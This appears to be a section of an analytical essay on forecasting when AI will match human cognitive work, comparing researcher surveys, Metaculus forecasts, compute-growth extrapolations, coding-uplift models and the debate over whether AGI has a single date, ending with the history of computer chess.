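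A more informative figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If that work no longer took people any time, the speed-up would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. The actual gain from this work should be smaller because people still supervised it. But the calculation leaves out Claude's help with the work that people lead. Anthropic based its estimate on ratings by its own models, so the estimate needs independent confirmation.

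OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher. Its later figures show that automation is uneven across tasks. In November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If failures were independent, a project that needed one task of each kind would succeed without human help only about 20% of the time, because good monitoring can't make up for code that doesn't work.

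OpenAI's leaders nevertheless expect the effect to grow. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers of accelerating progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and it credited the unusually good result of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building later AI models a major factor in recent gains.

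The two statements may be compatible. If each new advance is harder to find than the last, AI's help could be essential just to keep progress steady. The effect could also have grown during the autumn. To tell these explanations apart, Google DeepMind would need to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, for example by having comparable teams work with and without it.

Scientists outside the AI industry also report both faster work and new bottlenecks. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would allow at most about 21% more work of the same kind.

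About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of hypotheses can mean they have more good ideas to choose from. But a hypothesis adds little to scientific output until someone tests it, and in many fields testing still takes laboratory time that AI can't supply.

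## Estimating when the crossing happens

Computer scientists usually forecast when a capable system will first exist, while economists forecast when AI will measurably change productivity or jobs. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. The researcher is predicting when AI will reach a capability threshold, while the economist is predicting when it will reach something closer to the output threshold.

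### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the largest survey of AI researchers, collected forecasts in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. Some forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance by 2047 for every task, but not until 2116 for every occupation.

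That gap of 69 years is hard to justify, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may have made full automation seem further away.

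Both questions are about when AI will reach a capability threshold. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 date as one that also requires economic deployment, but respondents were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Both questions also cover physical work, such as surgery and house wiring. A question about cognitive tasks alone would probably have produced earlier dates.

The format of the answers also affected the dates, though much less than the choice between tasks and occupations. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) in the first format and 34 years away (2057) in the second. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each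 person's three answers and averaged the curves, so the 2047 estimate combines both formats.

The date had also moved a long way in a year, as a similar survey in 2022 had put the 50% point at 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation. The 2023 respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release, long before AI agents could complete day-long software projects, so their 2047 estimate is old evidence of what experts think now.

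### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

More recent expert forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It also surveys *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

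The panel's definition of AGI almost fully defines the capability threshold for cognitive work. A commercially available system has to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they perform. The benchmark is professionals' performance in 2025, and running the AI may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. An AI that failed one task in ten in every occupation could therefore qualify. An AI that cost four times as much as the staff it outperformed could also qualify, although few employers would have a reason to use it. A footnote to the same report gives a stricter definition based on top human performance, so it is not entirely clear which definition the panel's dates refer to.

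The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Headlines tend to give the median date without the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. If a single forecaster held the experts' median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%. The experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065 if it arrives before 2100, so the overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

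AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the expert panel agrees that it exists. This avoids having to choose a test years in advance, but it means the forecasts are for when the panel will agree. That could be years after a system first meets the definition, particularly if nobody has measured its performance in every occupation.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, uses fixed tests instead. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces most of the criteria for its main AGI question. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and can exchange text, images and audio. It must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions when connected to suitable robot hardware, and average at least 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects. It is also tested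 on interview-level programming problems.

Unlike most definitions of AGI, these tests require robotics but don't involve doing a job. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the exam questions, so the date probably depends mostly on the long Turing test and the model car. A delay in robotics could push back the Metaculus date by years without affecting cognitive work.

Metaculus has a separate question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), with easier tests that require no robot. Its median was October 2027 in late October 2025. A Metaculus page from 2026 showed June 2028, but by mid-2026 the median had moved back to September 2027. The table shows how the median for the main question has changed, including two figures from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

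| When people made the forecast | Median date for general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | Sarma and colleagues |
| 2022 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Almost all of the change came between 2020 and 2023. Between 2023 and early 2026, the forecast moved a year and a half later, even though AI systems improved enormously. The middle half of the mid-2026 forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036, so quoting only November 2030 implies much more precision than the forecasters intended.

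Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small play-money market with the same criteria, has shown an expected date in 2036. That date is an average, which a few very late guesses can push years beyond the median.

The expert panel's date of 2050 is 20 years later than Metaculus's 2030, partly because their definitions differ. A system could pass four tests long before it outperformed strong professionals in every office occupation. Sarma and colleagues expect forecasting platforms to give earlier dates because a platform has to narrow AGI down to something it can check. The participants also differ, and Metaculus may attract people who expect fast progress. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require asking both groups both questions.

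### Growth in the amount of AI labour

Forecasts of the capacity threshold can start from measured trends. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply this approach to research, one kind of cognitive work. They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. *Human–AI parity* is reached when AI research effort equals that of the actual human researchers.

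If current trends continue until parity, they calculate, AI research effort would then be growing at least 25-fold a year:

2.5 (hardware for running models) × 10 (efficiency of running them) = 25

The factor of 10 is based largely on falling prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when it came out in late 2022, and by early 2025 customers could get a better model for about $0.04. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point to *effective training compute*, the computing power used for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. It was growing more than 10-fold a year, and doubling it very roughly halves the cost of running a model at a given level of ability. Based on an informal estimate by Anthropic, improvements made after the main training, such as better use of tools, might add another factor of 3, which would bring the total to 75.

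Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows 25-fold, an increase of 2,400%. That is 600 times the human rate, which is the basis for the claim that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human labour. This comparison of growth rates doesn't show how close the two totals are, so estimating when they will be equal also requires knowing how much research AI does today.

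Genewein and colleagues give a lower figure, 10-fold a year, for growth in a related quantity, the world's *effective compute*. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, then round down from 11.25. At that rate, effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold in a decade, so someone who can run one copy of a model today could then run more copies than there are people.

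Efficiency accounts for the difference between the two estimates. Genewein and colleagues assume faster growth in hardware (1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, compared with 2.5) but much slower growth in efficiency (3, compared with 10). They chose a deliberately cautious efficiency figure, and they cite other research that puts the gain from algorithms at about 6-fold a year. With that figure, their total would be 22.5, close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse may count some of the gain from better chips twice, because they multiply falling prices by growing hardware.

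A reasonable range for growth in the supply of a fixed kind of AI labour is 10- to 25-fold a year while these trends last. The measured 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity is lower because it covers only hardware, not gains from more efficient models. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect their own trends to slow. They think training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other inputs, and algorithms could become 1,000 times as efficient. Together, these would be a ten-million-fold increase, which averages only 5-fold a year over a decade.

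### How much the conversion rate changes the date

People disagree by large factors about how much AI work equals an hour of human work. Fast growth makes those disagreements less important for the date. If AI labour grows *g*-fold a year, a disagreement by a factor of *F* moves the date of the capacity threshold by

years = log F / log g

The table gives the shift for three growth rates. The factor of 750 is the ratio between the high and low ends of Epoch AI's estimate of how many digital workers OpenAI could run in 2025.

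| Disagreement | 4.6-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.5 years | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |
| 100-fold | 3.0 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 750-fold | 4.3 years | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |

If one person thinks AI needs an hour to match an hour of human work and another thinks it needs 100, their estimated crossing dates differ by about a year and a half at 20-fold annual growth. They would need to disagree by a factor of 8,000 for the dates to differ by three years.

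Epoch's figures can be used to estimate a rough date for the crossing. Its median estimate, scaled up to all the world's AI chips, came to about 220 million full-time workers around the start of 2026. If that number grows 4.6-fold a year, it would match the 700 million to 1 billion people who do mainly cognitive work after nine to twelve months, around the end of 2026. Scaling up the bottom of Epoch's interval in the same way gives 12.5 million workers, a number that would grow to match the human total in the second half of 2028. The top of the interval gives 9.4 billion, which was already far above the human total at the start of 2026.

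Even the lowest of these estimates is consistent with Altman's prediction for the end of 2028, but the calculation favors AI by assuming that every chip runs models and none train new ones. If only a fifth of the chips ran models, every date would be about a year later. If growth slowed to 3.3-fold a year, the lowest estimate would put the crossing in mid-2029. More efficient models would make the dates earlier. None of these changes moves the crossing by a decade, so for work that AI can already do, the choice of date matters less than the size of the disagreements suggests.

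#### Tasks that AI can't do at any scale

The formula works only if some amount of AI labour equals an hour of human labour. Suppose that an AI solves a kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts and that a program can recognise the correct solution with little computation. Each solution then takes 1,000 attempts on average, which delays the crossing by 2.3 years at 20-fold annual growth. If the AI never solves that kind of problem, more attempts don't help, so *F* is infinite and the formula gives no date. Extra attempts also help little when nobody can tell which one succeeded.

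If AI could do 60% of cognitive work, measured in human hours, a capacity date would apply only to that 60%. Excluding the other 40% lowers the human total, which makes the date about two months earlier at 20-fold annual growth, or four months earlier at 4.6-fold. However fast companies install chips, this trend gives no date for the excluded work until somebody develops a system that can do it.

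More computing power can help with that too, because it allows larger training runs and more experiments, but how much it helps is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues consider a case in which each equal step in ability takes exponentially more effective compute, so even 10-fold annual growth in compute produces only steady progress. In another case, ability rises in proportion to effective compute and therefore grows exponentially. They think the truth could be either case or anything in between.

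An older method of forecasting AI ability from computing power estimates when developers could afford to train a model comparable to the human brain. Sarma and colleagues describe the best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, which put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. Analysts who later updated such forecasts with more recent trends got dates around 2030. But modest changes in assumptions about the brain can move the result by decades, and nobody has shown that a model with as much computing power as a brain would have a brain's abilities.

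### Extrapolating capability itself

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries more directly to estimate when AI will reach a given capability. Its main milestone is the *Automated Coder*, which the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone covers one occupation at one company, but it resembles the output threshold in that the company would lose more by giving up the AI than by giving up the people.

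The project first dated this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls this method serviceable but lists serious weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the trend will speed up, and small differences in this assumption lead to very different dates.

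The project now prefers to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simple version assumes that the gain above normal speed, which is the uplift minus one, keeps doubling at a constant rate:

months = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from the summer of 2026, the crossing would happen in the spring of 2028.

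| Present uplift | Doubling time | Required uplift | Time until Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |

The second row uses the requirement from the project's full model, which adds only four months. The present uplift matters more. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 found a typical estimate of 4, while METR's measurements ranged from 1.04 to 1.2. According to the AI Futures Project, employees probably overestimate their gains. METR thinks its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might have them work without it. These figures put the milestone anywhere from spring 2027 to spring 2030.

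Another method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about 10-fold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The project found that the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave quite similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is a weak reason, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

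In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the summer update moved the project's forecasts slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, another member, gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The project's model gives close to 70% and 90% for those dates, but he thinks its estimates are overconfident.

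The model's relevant milestone for cognitive work as a whole is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this comes after the Automated Coder, and how long after depends on how much automated coding speeds up AI research. There is much less evidence for this part of the forecast, since no company has yet automated all of its coding.

All of the project's dates assume that AI development proceeds as fast as technically possible. If governments or companies slowed it down, the crossing would come later, even if every number in the model were right.

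### Dates for the output threshold

None of these methods directly dates the point at which AI produces more than people do. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, which found that productivity rose across whole sectors two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. Factories had to buy new machines, whereas companies can deliver software over the internet almost at once. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Neither example establishes how long an insurance company would take to reorganise its work around a capable AI.

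Forecasters on Metaculus have estimated employment and economic growth five years after AGI. The median of 28 forecasts for the share of the US population in employment was 39.7%, compared with roughly 60% now. If they are right, the employment rate would still be about two-thirds of today's. The median of 35 forecasts for world economic growth was 7.4% a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but far below the explosive growth that some models predict. These samples are small, and neither forecast covers the share of output that would come from AI.

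AI companies' revenue comes closer to measuring output, because it shows what customers pay for AI's work. But prices for a fixed level of performance have been falling by a factor of about 13 a year, so revenue can grow slowly while the amount of work AI does grows fast. Extrapolating revenue would also miss the value employers produce with AI beyond what they pay for it.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

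Nobody has a track record in predicting AGI, because forecasters don't yet accept that any such prediction has come true. Some forecasts of smaller milestones can now be checked, and they show that people have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

Experts have recently expected specific technical milestones to arrive later than they did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof ten months later. That doesn't make the median forecast wrong, but the proof came earlier than it suggested. If the experts thought each year equally likely to bring the breakthrough, a 60% chance over 15 years implies about a 6%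 chance in the first year.

The panel's forecast for time horizons fared similarly. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Forecasts of broader milestones have sometimes been too early. According to The Decoder, Metaculus users in 2023 expected weakly general AI by January 2026. The forecasting question was still open in mid-2026, and the median forecast was more than a year away. A question like this can stay open partly because nobody has run all the required tests on a single system.

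In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with detailed predictions for each stage, and it has since graded those predictions. It found that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. The scenario was less accurate about politics. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen. The project could have graded itself generously, but few other forecasters have published predictions detailed enough to grade.

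Surveys of AI researchers have been better at recording progress than at anticipating it. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task changed only from 2061 to 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey, went back to people who had answered in 2016 and found that their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. Language models began to improve rapidly soon after. The 2060 estimate moved 13 years earlier in 2023, after the public had already seen what the models could do.

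Older predictions also show moving-horizon bias, in which people place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. Sarma and colleagues caution that the evidence comes from a limited set of predictions. Still, the 2023 survey's median of 2047 was 24 years away, and after three years of rapid progress, the expert panel's 2026 forecast of 2050 was also 24 years away. This may be a coincidence, since the two groups answered different questions.

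### Objections to extrapolating trends

Every exponential trend in AI will end at some point, because chips, electricity, money and data are limited. Extrapolating a trend can't predict when it will end. Genewein and colleagues expect physical limits to eventually turn exponential growth into an S-shaped curve, but they think those limits may be some way off. Growth at the present rate to the end of the decade would multiply effective compute by about 1,000, and they see no obstacle that is certain to prevent it. This objection matters much less for the capacity threshold than for the capability threshold, because the estimates above need the trend to last only one to three years.

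Growth could also speed up. If AI does a rising share of AI research, each improvement helps to produce the next one, and a forecast based on past growth would put the crossing too late. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about an argument for such a feedback loop, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct. But researchers may also run out of easy improvements, in which case AI's help would only keep progress at its old rate. The AI Futures Project includes both effects in its model, but their relative strength is a guess until companies publish better data on their own research.

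Treating capability as one trend may also be a mistake. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that at the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% time horizon of hours or days on the same tasks. If this is right, two people could extrapolate from the same models to dates many years apart, because one cares about tasks with automatic checks and the other about work that has to be right the first time. Averaging their dates would not help an employer with either kind of work.

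Chip sales, benchmark scores, prices and revenue have all grown fast at the same time, and supporters of extrapolation can reply that several imperfect trends are better evidence than one, particularly when different groups measure them. But none of these trends measures whether AI can settle a dispute between colleagues or learn an unfamiliar job over several months. The case for a near date on the capability threshold depends on such abilities improving along with the measured ones. Checking this would require testing those abilities on successive models, and few such tests exist so far.

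## Whether one date is enough

People who believe that AGI has already arrived disagree by years about when it did. Sloan (2026), in *Winter Garden*, dates it to 2020, when OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could do many language tasks better than models trained for each of them. He compares it to crossing a state line without noticing the sign. *AGI is Here* calls newer models "minimum viable AGI" but says that Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 or Claude Code, all from 2025, might already have qualified. According to Scientific American, Altman told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time, and that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year.

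Better definitions would remove some of this disagreement. Sloan compared GPT-3 with other programs, not with people, so 2020 doesn't mark any of the three thresholds. But even a well-defined date might not be worth reporting, and several researchers think it isn't.

### The case against a single date

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear end point because everyone could see whether the bomb exploded, and its use had immediate consequences. They argue that no level of AI capability differs in kind from the levels just below it, and that reaching any level changes little until companies build products around the AI, train their staff and reorganise. Those changes took decades with electricity, computing and the internet.

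Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect. Tests are easy to run, but developers can train a model to pass them without making it useful. Meeting OpenAI's definition, an AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would matter more than passing a test, but they say this definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of the AI. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. No laboratory test can settle that, so people might learn what a system was capable of only years after its release.

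The human work that AI is compared against also changes. When AI makes a task cheap, the task accounts for less of the economy's value, and people switch to work that AI can't yet do. "Most economically valuable work" then refers to different tasks.

The essay's argument about adoption is strong for the output threshold, but its claim that adoption takes decades is less certain. By September 2026, sixteen months after the essay appeared, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions. AI spreads most easily in an AI company, so this is weak evidence of how fast an insurer will change. The contrast supports another of the essay's points, that useful automation may reach different sectors at very different times.

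Ethan Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2, described in One Useful Thing, shows how one system can be past the threshold in some respects and short of it in others. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and he calls the model "jagged AGI". In one test, he asked it to find an open question in research on entrepreneurship and write a paper. The model estimated that new company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to register its plans publicly in advance, and it failed to do so.

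In another test, the model rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was so dull that he called it "a brutal slog". The model fixed such faults within minutes once someone pointed them out, but it hadn't identified them itself.

AI can already write a research paper if a supervisor will edit it, but not yet if the paper has to be publishable as it stands. These are one professor's impressions of tasks he chose himself, and he notes that nobody has fully checked the paper's results. They are still useful evidence that AI's performance is uneven even within a single project, so dividing work into finer tasks may not produce a clear date either.

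Genewein and colleagues suggest that the arrival of AGI may be better pictured as a series of transformative changes than as a single step. One reason is that different people gain access to the same ability at different times. If the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, which they consider conservative, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. At the same rate, if a search like the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof cost $4 million, its cost would fall to $1,000 in six years. If costs fell 13-fold a year, as prices for fixed benchmark scores have since 2023, that drop would take a little over three years.

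Genewein and colleagues present this as a possibility that depends on progress continuing to accelerate. They also keep using the terms AGI and ASI, treating intelligence as a continuum on which the two can mark widely separated regions without exact borders.

### The case for a date

A vague boundary, like the one between day and night, can still have clear cases on either side. ELIZA was not AGI by any definition in use, and a system that beat the best human team at every cognitive task would be AGI by nearly all of them. Disagreement about the systems in between is a reason to give a date with a margin. If the defensible dates run from 2027 to 2032, "around 2030" is still an informative estimate, even though it is vague.

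The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving uses a comparison to explain why definitions of AGI seem to be failing just as systems get close to meeting them. Someone driving from New York to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, doesn't need a more exact destination at the start. Near the end of the drive, they have to choose between San Francisco and San Jose. The Bay Area is still a real place, but it is too large to tell them which way to go.

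The choice between definitions of general AI matters more as the forecast date gets closer. In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI in about 2070, so a three-year gap between the dates for two definitions was only 6% of the expected wait. By mid-2026, the median forecast was November 2030, and the same gap was about two-thirds of the wait. This assumes that the definitions would be met only a few years apart. If AI outperformed experts at most office tasks in 2028 but could not learn a new profession until 2060, the 32-year gap would have been large even compared with the wait expected in 2020.

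In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd accepts that any line on a continuous scale is arbitrary but considers human level the natural place to draw it. An AI with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive. An AI that can do almost everything people do can act independently, so it is more like an addition to the labour supply, and it could also do the research that improves AI. Todd concludes that the models of early 2026 hadn't reached this level, because they were worse than almost all humans at running anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

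#### Contracts and laws

Another argument for a definite date is that a contract, a law or a promise to add safeguards needs an event to trigger it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had such a trigger from 2019. According to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's board could declare on its own that the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft would then lose its rights to the technology. On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced this clause with a fixed date in 2032.

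A calendar date suits two companies dividing up property because it leaves nothing to argue about, but it is a poor basis for a safety commitment. A promise to add safeguards in 2032 does nothing about a system that becomes dangerous in 2028. OpenAI's 2018 charter ties a commitment to AI's progress instead. The company promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. But OpenAI would have a strong interest in denying that a rival had come so close. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the opposite incentive, which is that a company may gain investors and customers by declaring its own system to be AGI.

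Laws often replace a vague boundary with a sharp one that is easier to check. People mature gradually, but many laws set adulthood at eighteen, which a court can verify from a date of birth. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers could set that number without agreeing on what AGI is. Laws and contracts that need a trigger therefore have good reason to use a sharp line, but each can set its own.

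#### Whether fast growth brings the dates together

Separate dates matter less if they fall close together. Suppose one occupation needs an AI with a score of 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and another needs 208. At the trend of 14 points a year, AI reaches the two scores two years apart. At about twice that rate, as in autumn 2026, the gap is about one year. If automated research made progress ten times as fast as the trend, the gap would be about ten weeks, and most people would treat the two dates as one event.

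Todd puts the chance that AI can automate AI research before 2029 at about 25%, and thinks fully general AI could follow soon after. But faster progress shortens a gap only if both abilities improve with it. An occupation that depends on something the index doesn't measure, such as learning a job over several months, might not follow the index at all. Adoption could also stay slow while capability improved quickly, which would bring the dates for the capability threshold close together but leave the dates for the output threshold spread out.

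### Where the two sides disagree

Much of this debate is between people who mean different thresholds. Someone who predicts the capability threshold for 2028 can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow adoption, because the prediction is about what AI will be able to do. Likewise, a new model's strong test result doesn't rebut their argument about adoption. In AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that readers moved towards their view after GPT-5 disappointed them, since one product release should barely change anyone's view of AI's long-term course. By the same reasoning, an impressive release like Fable 5.2 shouldn't count for much against them, but fast adoption across many industries would.

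AGI's arrival could also have a date even if people could identify it only in retrospect. In December 2008, the committee that dates American recessions announced that one had begun a year earlier. Such a date is useful to historians and to forecasting tournaments that can wait to resolve their questions, but not to an employer who has to decide this month whether to hire.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to a different step. In this account, Narayanan and Kapoor reason from "the effects arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies" and then to "AI is normal". The objection is right that gradual effects can add up to something unlike any earlier technology. It doesn't rescue a single date, though, because oliviahelens also allows that the effects may be gradual at first.

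The two sides do disagree about whether any capability level is special. Todd thinks human level is, largely because an AI that can do research could greatly speed up progress. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks to prevent this, because some abilities may require data from real-world interaction, computing power is limited, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglect better ones. But they concede that they could be wrong, that self-improvement might bring sudden changes, and that early warning systems for it are important.

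Narayanan and Kapoor say that AGI could exist without self-improvement, or self-improvement without AGI. Todd similarly thinks AI could automate its own research before it can do most other jobs. If so, the date to watch is when AI research is automated. Toner (2026) argues more generally that anyone who predicts a sudden change should name the milestone that will cause it and explain why.

### What happened in chess

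Machines have long since overtaken people at chess, so its history shows how many dates one crossing can have.

| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| A program beats a grandmaster in a tournament (Deep Thought against Bent Larsen) | November 1988 |
| A program beats world champion Garry Kasparov in a fast official game (Chess Genius) | 1994 |
| A program beats Kasparov in a game at normal speed (Deep Blue) | February 1996 |
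| A program beats Kasparov in a match (Deep Blue) | May 1997 |
| Last known human win over a top program in normal tournament conditions (Ruslan Ponomariov against Fritz) | November 2005 |
| World champion Vladimir Kramnik loses the last major match against a program (Deep Fritz) | December 2006 |
| Programs alone overtake people working with programs | roughly 2013 to 2017 |

The date usually given for computers overtaking humans at chess is 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½. But Kasparov had no access to Deep Blue's recent games, while its team could study hundreds of his, and IBM refused a rematch. Three matches between leading players and programs in 2002 and 2003 ended in draws. If the standard were that machines win reliably, the date would be around 2005 or 2006.

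Kasparov introduced the idea of people playing chess with computers as partners at an event in León, Spain, in 1998. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that these teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best programs in open tournaments held from 2005 to 2008. Two amateurs who were expert at using chess software unexpectedly won the first tournament. Their advantage came from knowing when to trust which program, a skill that hardly existed before chess programs.

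Nobody can say exactly when human-computer chess teams lost their advantage over computers alone. The economist Tyler Cowen already found it hard to see in 2013, and *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* puts its end in the mid-2010s. Kasparov was still confident in 2017 that a team with a good operator could beat the top machines. That year a program won a major freestyle tournament and the best human-computer team came third, but one tournament is weak evidence.

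*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) separates two claims that are easy to confuse here. *Augmentation* means that a person does better with the machine than without it. *Synergy* means that the team also does better than the machine alone:

S(A+H) > the higher of S(A) and S(H)

Here S(A+H) is the team's score, and S(A) and S(H) are the scores of the AI and the human working separately. A grandmaster using a modern chess program scores far higher than the grandmaster alone, but probably no higher than the program alone. A company that reports higher productivity from staff using AI has usually shown only augmentation, meaning that staff do better with the AI than without it, because it hasn't tested the AI by itself.

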